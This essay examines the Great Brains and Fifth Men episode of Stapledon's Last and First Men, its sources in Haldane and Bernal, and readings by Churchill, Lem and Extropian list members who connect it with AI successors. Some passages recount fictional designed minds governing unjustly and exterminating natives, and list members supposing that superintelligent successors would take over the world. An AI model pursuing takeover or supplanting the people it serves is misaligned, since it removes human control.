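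Chris Pak's chapter *Landscaping Nature's Otherness in Pre-1960s Terraforming and Proto-Gaian Stories*, in his *Terraforming* (2016), cites a test by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Sparrow thinks that remaking another planet could be legitimate, though regrettable, if people were genuinely reluctant, fully knew what they were destroying, and had no other way for humanity to survive. The Fifth Men fail this test. They were reluctant, but they did not know what they were destroying, and they had rejected an alternative that they thought would probably make them lose their harmony. It is also doubtful that a test for remaking planets could justify killing a civilization.

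After the slaughter, the Fifth Men swung between haunting guilt and a belief that the killing was terrible but right. In the second mood, they held that they had killed without hate, "indeed, rather in love", because the crews had come to admire the natives while hunting them. They even felt that the killing had sharpened their spiritual sense. This is more disturbing than the Great Brains' lack of any feeling about their victims. The narrator calls the guilt "unreasoning" at the time, but much later he describes the natives as "murdered for man's sake".

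### Decline and the later successions

The Fifth Men did not do well on Venus. Standard Ebooks' *Humanity on Venus* describes explosions in the new atmosphere, a plague of the digestive organs and a failure of nerve caused partly by guilt. Then a second plague exposed a weakness in their design. Human tissue had never fully assimilated the Martian units, and in weakened bodies the units multiplied out of control, causing a kind of cancer of the nervous system. Survivors burned the books. Telepathy disappeared along with the units, and the species, which had always been prone to mutation because it was artificial, split into seal-like hunters and a small, dull-witted land people. The land people were the Sixth Men, a species nobody had designed.

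Several later species did design successors. The Tenth to Fifteenth Men, on Neptune, evolved without a designer.

| Species | Who designed it | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Seventh Men | The Sixth Men, who longed to fly | Happy for nearly a hundred million years, then ruled by their own flightless offspring |
| Eighth Men | The flightless offspring of the Seventh | Wealthy, complacent engineers |
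| Ninth Men | The Eighth Men, in haste, to settle Neptune | Too delicate for the planet; their descendants became animals |
| Sixteenth Men | The Fifteenth, "to supersede themselves" | A long and brilliant career |
| Seventeenth Men | The Sixteenth, over a hundred million years | Tortured by flaws their makers could not comprehend; soon designed a replacement |
| Eighteenth Men (the Last Men) | The Seventeenth | The narrator's own species |

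The story of the Seventh Men is the closest to that of the Great Brains. The Seventh Men used to kill infants who could not fly, but when such births became common, they spared the cleverest to do biological research. These flightless people envied a happiness they could not share, took refuge in science and came to rule the world. They ordered that every winged infant be mutilated or killed. The last million fliers flew into a volcano rather than live under them.

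The Ninth Men failed for another reason. Their makers designed them as miniature versions of themselves, but life on Neptune required something tougher and much less human. Stapledon reports no war between makers and successors in the three designed successions that followed, but he covers them so briefly that this is weak evidence that they went smoothly.

The Last Men replace themselves continually. Though potentially immortal, they keep having children of a higher type than themselves. As the children mature, they take over the work of less perfect adults, who "elect to retire from life", or die, once they realize that they are no longer of service. The adults are in something like the Great Brains' position, since every child is superior to them in some respect and they can never understand what is new in him. But a mother looks after her child for about a century, and he then spends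 more than a thousand years growing up in the community he will later help to run, so nobody has to surrender to a rival people. The arrangement depends on adults agreeing to die when they are outclassed, and it is hard to tell how freely they agree, because the narrator says that the purpose of the race "presides absolutely" in every mind.

Unlike the Fifth Men, the Last Men did not think that immortality would be a disaster. They expected to stop having children once they had perfected the species, and to live for ever in the prime of life. They will not get the chance, because they are close to extinction when the narrator writes.

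## Why do later readers connect the episode with designing minds?

The idea of people designing their successors predates Stapledon. In *Science Fiction* (2021), quoted by Boyarkina, the critic Sherryl Vint says that he took the idea of the engineered species from *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (1924), by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. She counts the Fourth to Ninth Men as engineered, but nobody designed the Sixth. According to Pisarski's *Human, super-human, anti-human* (2021), Haldane looks forward in *Daedalus* to genetic improvement, an end to disease and old age, and perhaps immortality.

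A later Haldane essay, "The Last Judgment" (1927), is closer to the story of the Fifth Men, and the overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence. In Pisarski's summary, its people live for three thousand years, the Moon disintegrates, and a new kind of human, bred to live on Venus, has an extra sense for radiation that works like telepathy. The Great Brains gave the Fifth Men a lifespan of at least three thousand years and a telepathic sense that runs on radiation, and the Fifth Men later fled to Venus to escape the falling Moon.

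But Stapledon changed Haldane's moral. In Haldane's story, the radiation sense becomes a means of discipline, and the resulting collective being cares little for individuals, which Haldane presents as a sacrifice needed for survival. The Great Brains feared this outcome and designed the Fifth Men to avoid it. Pisarski also points out that Haldane's engineered colonists are subservient and benevolent, and never revolt. Twice within two chapters of Stapledon's novel, a designed species goes to war with its makers. Pisarski adds that Stapledon brought in machines as our most durable successors, but this is hard to find in the novel, where all eighteen species are made of flesh.

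The physicist J. D. Bernal described something closer to the Great Brains. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), he expected people to replace more and more of the body with synthetic parts. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, quote his verdict that "normal man is an evolutionary dead end". Bernal thought distaste for mechanization would be one of the main obstacles, and that humanity might split into two races, one natural and the other intellectual and technological. The Third Men's quarrel over the super-brain is similar, but Stapledon makes the bodiless intellect the dead end. Boyarkina says that entries in Stapledon's diaries "hint" at the influence of Haldane, Bernal and Huxley. This is weak evidence of Bernal's influence, since his book came out only a year before the novel.

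Taylor and Dorin's history also helps show what was unusual about the episode. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would surpass us partly because they would be free of feeling. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), factory-made workers without feelings cause no trouble until a scientist experiments with giving them pain and irritability. They then come to despise their masters and rise up. Both writers treat feeling as something a manufactured mind is better off, or at least safer, without. The Great Brains, who are manufactured minds, come to the opposite conclusion about themselves.

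### What Stapledon said in his own voice

Stapledon returned to the subject in his 1948 lecture to the British Interplanetary Society, "Interplanetary Man?", which Crawford (2012) discusses in detail in *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man*. Stapledon proposed altering the Moon, Mars and Venus to suit people, and altering people to suit the planets. He said that with enough biological knowledge and "eugenical technique", it might be possible to breed new human types, or to construct "quasi-human races" in some other way.

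Stapledon disagreed with the Fifth Men on this point, since they had found the idea of changing themselves repugnant. He also disagreed with them about Venus. He said that a war with the natives of another planet could end only in the extinction of one side or the other, and that neither outcome was desirable. He hoped instead for a "mutually profitable symbiosis", which he thought humanity could achieve only if it united first.

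In the lecture, Stapledon also explains that the purpose of all this remaking is to "make the most of man". He doubted that scientific curiosity would be the deciding motive for settling other planets, and he was contemptuous of doing it to get rich. Above all, he wanted to develop what he called spirituality, which he defined as "sensitive and intelligent awareness of things in the universe (including persons)". The Great Brains had the intelligence but hardly any of the sensitivity, and they were aware of persons mainly as apparatus. The definition summarizes fairly well what they wanted from the Fifth Men. But the breeding that Stapledon proposed in 1948 was meant to fit people to strange environments, and he offered no method for deciding what a new kind of mind should care about.

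### Churchill's lop-sided creatures

Winston Churchill was among the first readers to use the novel in an argument about manufacturing people. His essay *Fifty Years Hence* (1931) predicts that within half a century it may be possible to grow people "under glass" and interfere with their mental development to produce beings "specialized to thought or toil". He expected the laws of a Christian civilization to prevent this, but feared that Soviet Russia might welcome such "lop-sided creatures".

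Near the end, Churchill describes but does not name a book he has read "the other day", about fifteen or sixteen races of men who rise and fall over tens of millions of years. Langworth, in *How Olaf Stapledon Inspired Churchill's Vision*, credits the literary scholar Paul Alkon with identifying it as *Last and First Men*.

Churchill takes his example of specialized beings from *R.U.R.*, though one specialized to thought resembles a Great Brain and one specialized to toil resembles one of their automata. The only species he describes from Stapledon is the last one. He asks what good its powers did it, when it knew no more than we do about why we are here. The Great Brains had the same complaint about their own science. Churchill wanted "Mercy, Pity, Peace and Love" to grow as fast as knowledge and looked to religion and moral philosophy for them, whereas the Great Brains tried to produce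 them by engineering.

### The Extropians' argument

Seventy years later, the Great Brains were mentioned on the mailing list of the Extropians, a movement whose members hoped to use technology to overcome human limits, including death. Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* names the philosopher Max More as the movement's founder and lists the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec as associates. These readers were well disposed to Stapledon. In early 2001, Ust told the list in *Re: Last & First Men* that Stapledon's work should probably be required reading for them, though he regretted its "basically tragic sense of life".

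In March 2001 list member Jim Fehlinger offered the Great Brains as an example of minds that used "pure logic" to find a fatal flaw in themselves, and then built a replacement that better balanced reason and feeling. The phrase overstates the role of logic, because the Great Brains learned what they lacked by tormenting prisoners for thousands of years and noticing what the prisoners cared about. The pages that Fehlinger (2001) copied out for the list in *Re: CHAT: Great Brains* include the cages but omit the experiments and what they taught the Great Brains about love and art. Someone who had read only this extract would think that the Great Brains had found their flaw by introspection.

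J. R. Molloy raised the problem that a race with a good balance of logic and emotion might also find itself flawed and design a superior successor. That successor might then conclude that it too was obsolete, "unless, of course, Moore's Law does not apply to Great Brains". (Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles every couple of years.) Fehlinger replied by citing the Last Men, who retire from life when their improved children outclass them.

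That shows Stapledon had thought of the problem, but his answer concerns the eighteenth species. Molloy's question is about the Fifth Men, who never decided that they were obsolete, although their makers had intended them as a transitional type. A mind can find itself obsolete only if it has some standard that it fails to meet. The Great Brains had one, because they wanted full knowledge and could see that they would not get it. The Fifth Men most admired the harmony they already had, so they had little reason to look for a replacement.

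In *Re: CHAT: Great Brains*, Molloy (2001) mistook an extract about the Last Men for one about the Great Brains, and said that retiring so meekly made them sound like robots. He also expected machines that solve problems to arrive long before machines with any spiritual life, because people pay well for expertise, while some of the greatest spiritual geniuses have been homeless beggars. The Third Men who built the first Great Brain wanted answers and good government. They did not ask for a being that could love, and Molloy's remark suggests that most customers wouldn't either.

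The sharpest objection came from a member who signed himself Zero Powers. He said the story turned out as it did because its author was a "species bigot" who assumed that the human mixture of emotion and logic was superior. Fehlinger replied that Stapledon was unusually hard on his own species. In *Star Maker* (1937), the careers of all eighteen human species are a dead end and a minor part of a cosmic history in which other beings achieve far more. Even that cosmos is a prototype, which its creator contemplates for an instant and discards. Stapledon thought we should champion intelligence and enlightenment even without hope of reward. Fehlinger compared this with the "theory of courage" that J. R. R. Tolkien found in Norse myth, where the gods are in the right even though they are bound to lose their last battle.

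Fehlinger's reply shows that Stapledon did not think humans would win, but the charge was that he took the human mixture as the pattern for a good mind. A person can believe that while also thinking humanity is doomed and unimportant. The specification of the Fifth Men would have been a better defense, because they do not have our mixture. The Great Brains revised every instinct and made all of them controllable. Even this would not fully answer Zero Powers, because the Great Brains learned what was worth wanting from a single species, which was human. They had also exterminated most of the other animals, so they had few other species to learn from.

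The thread then turned to machines. One member speculated about Great Brains arriving before people had superintelligent AI, and said that some would want to take over the world. Fehlinger replied that in the novel they do. The next day a member called Mitch compared the Great Brains' "supplanters" with the robots in Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), who inherit the world from us. He thought such successors would finish the job "in a snap", and might then make simulated worlds for their predecessors to live in until they were ready to catch up. Molloy liked this idea because it satisfied both the wish for transformation and the wish to preserve what already exists. In the novel, by contrast, the successors starved the Great Brains or blew them up.

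### Are the Great Brains an artificial intelligence?

Boyarkina makes the fullest case for reading the Great Brains as an anticipation of AI. She thinks Stapledon combined two ideas of the time, the calculating machine and the brain kept alive without a body. The Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres demonstrated an electromechanical calculating machine in Paris in 1920, and she assumes Stapledon would have noticed. The bodiless brain appears in Alexander Belyaev's *Professor Dowell's Head* (1925). She reads the Great Brains' failure as a warning to people who say that computers will make better decisions because they have no feelings. She also applies it to the question of whether AI can ever fully replace a human brain. If AI is a "mere bulk of brains", she argues, then on Stapledon's view it will need something more to solve the deeper intellectual problems.

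An obvious weakness of the comparison is that the Great Brains are alive. Their makers grew them from human germ cells, and even the astronomers' instruments, in HiLobrow's *LAST AND FIRST MEN (2)* (2026), are partly "natural excrescences of their own brains". Boyarkina partly allows for this by also reading the episode as a warning about merging bodies with machines. The biology matters because the Great Brains' troubles are those of a damaged human being. They crave things their ancestors' bodies could do, and they envy people who can still do them. A computer program would not inherit those cravings, though it might acquire other wishes in other ways.

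The Great Brains resemble AI in their position, regardless of what they are made of. People built them to out-think everyone else, let them govern because they succeeded, and found out too late what they cared about. When their research stalled, their first idea was to build a thousand times as many Great Brains.

The warning about feelings has weaker support in the novel. Boyarkina says that the Great Brains lack human emotions, and they do lack love and compassion. But they are full of curiosity, frustration and jealousy, and their government became unjust only after they had developed cravings they would not admit to. So the bad decisions in the story come at least partly from feelings the Great Brains had and did not recognize, which is a different and perhaps more believable danger than having no feelings.

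A novel also cannot show that a mind without love must get stuck, because Stapledon invented both the problem that defeated the Great Brains and the reason it defeated them. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematics problem that had been open since 1991. "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" describes how the company published the proof together with a computer-checkable version. This result is a reason not to treat the Great Brains' stall as a forecast, especially since nobody can say beforehand which problems are the deep ones. It does not refute Boyarkina, because the Great Brains also did brilliant science for three thousand years before they stalled on the essential nature of things.

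She also calls the Great Brains a dead-end branch of assisted evolution. They had no descendants by birth, but every later human species in the book, including the narrator's, descends from the pair of twins they made in a laboratory. Pisarski's account fits them better. He says that each of Stapledon's species perfects its most characteristic trait and then falls to something that trait had overshadowed. The Great Brains perfected intellect and then discovered what they had lost by doing so. The pattern fits the Fifth Men less well, because they were designed so that no trait would overshadow the rest, and they met disaster anyway.

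### Lem's complaint about the pace

The Polish novelist and critic Stanisław Lem raised a more basic objection in a 1970 book that discusses *Last and First Men* at length. *Lem on the Singularity and Great Filter, in 1970* (Broderick, 1999) quotes the main passages from an English translation. Lem holds that technology grows exponentially because each piece of knowledge can combine with all the others to produce more, and that Stapledon's history keeps an even pace only by ignoring this. His example applies directly to the Fifth Men. Once a species has discovered the structure of chromosomes, he says, "long millennia" cannot pass before it knows enough to direct its own development.

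The Great Brains had mastered heredity before they started, yet the project took them thousands of years. Stapledon writes that the specification alone "taxed even the ingenuity of the Great Brains". Events since 1930 support Lem's view. Crawford thinks it plausible that we will be able to re-engineer human beings for other planets before we can re-engineer the planets.

Some of the delay still makes sense. A Fifth Man takes two hundred years to grow up, so the Great Brains would have needed four centuries to see how the children of their first success turned out. Checking that he stays vigorous for three thousand years and then dies quickly would take three thousand years. Faster computing or better chemistry would speed up the design but would not shorten these tests much, unless the designers could predict a whole life from a sample of tissue. The Great Brains also spent much of the time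 neglecting the project or fighting over it.

Lem's law is also open to question on the point that matters most to the story. He assumes that knowledge will keep producing more knowledge, but in Stapledon's telling, the Great Brains' research slowed because their minds were unsuited to the problems that remained. The law doesn't account for such limits, so it won't persuade someone who thinks a mind can have them. Lem's argument about the engineering is stronger, because the Great Brains did not face that limit there.

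If he is right about that part, the episode changes a good deal. The Great Brains work slowly enough to debate their successor's lifespan, revise the plan and start again. Makers who could finish in a few decades would have less time to notice what they had left out. Their successors could also begin on a replacement almost at once, so Molloy's joke about Moore's Law would describe what normally happened, and a "transitional type" might last no longer than a generation.

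According to Lem, Stapledon avoided this because a history without the long collapses would have advanced so quickly that no artist could imagine it, making the book impossible to write. Broderick takes this argument as an early statement of what the novelist Vernor Vinge later called the singularity, the point beyond which accelerating technology makes the future unpredictable. Stapledon had partly come to the same view by 1948, when he told the Interplanetary Society that change was speeding up and that "the river of human life has reached a precipice".

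### Who took the idea further?

The novel had influential readers. According to an essay in The MIT Press Reader, the biologist Julian Huxley, who coined the word "transhumanism" in 1957, wrote to Stapledon to praise its "blend of imagination and scientific plausibility". The essay also traces Stapledon's influence on Jorge Luis Borges and on the physicist Freeman Dyson's idea of a shell built around a star, and suggests parallels with several later works of science fiction. None of these influences involves the Great Brains.

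Stapledon is a marginal figure in histories of machine intelligence. Taylor and Dorin cover a century of writing about machines that might replace us without mentioning him, which is reasonable, since he wrote about biological beings. George Dyson, Freeman's son, included him in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997). In *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines*, Suber lists him, spelled "Stapleton", among the nearly forgotten figures whom Dyson revived, but does not say which of his ideas Dyson used. Dyson argues in the book that intelligence is collective, so he could as easily have used Stapledon's telepathic group minds as the design of the Fifth Men.

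No source shows that the episode influenced research on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, took part in the Extropians' discussions at the time, and GBurch1 (2001), in *Re: ENTROPIAN ALERT!*, was arguing with him there two weeks before the Great Brains came up. But Yudkowsky does not appear in the surviving messages quoted here, and his presence on a busy mailing list is not evidence that he read that thread. The problem that the episode and alignment research have in common better explains their resemblance.

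Recent writers on AI successors can overlook the episode even where it would help them. In *The human era is ending* (2023), the philosopher John Gray complains that people who look forward to superhuman species "always imagine them as more knowing, not more playful or funnier", but he does not mention Stapledon. The Great Brains never joked themselves, yet they included humour in their specification for the Fifth Men, along with curiosity and tenderness.
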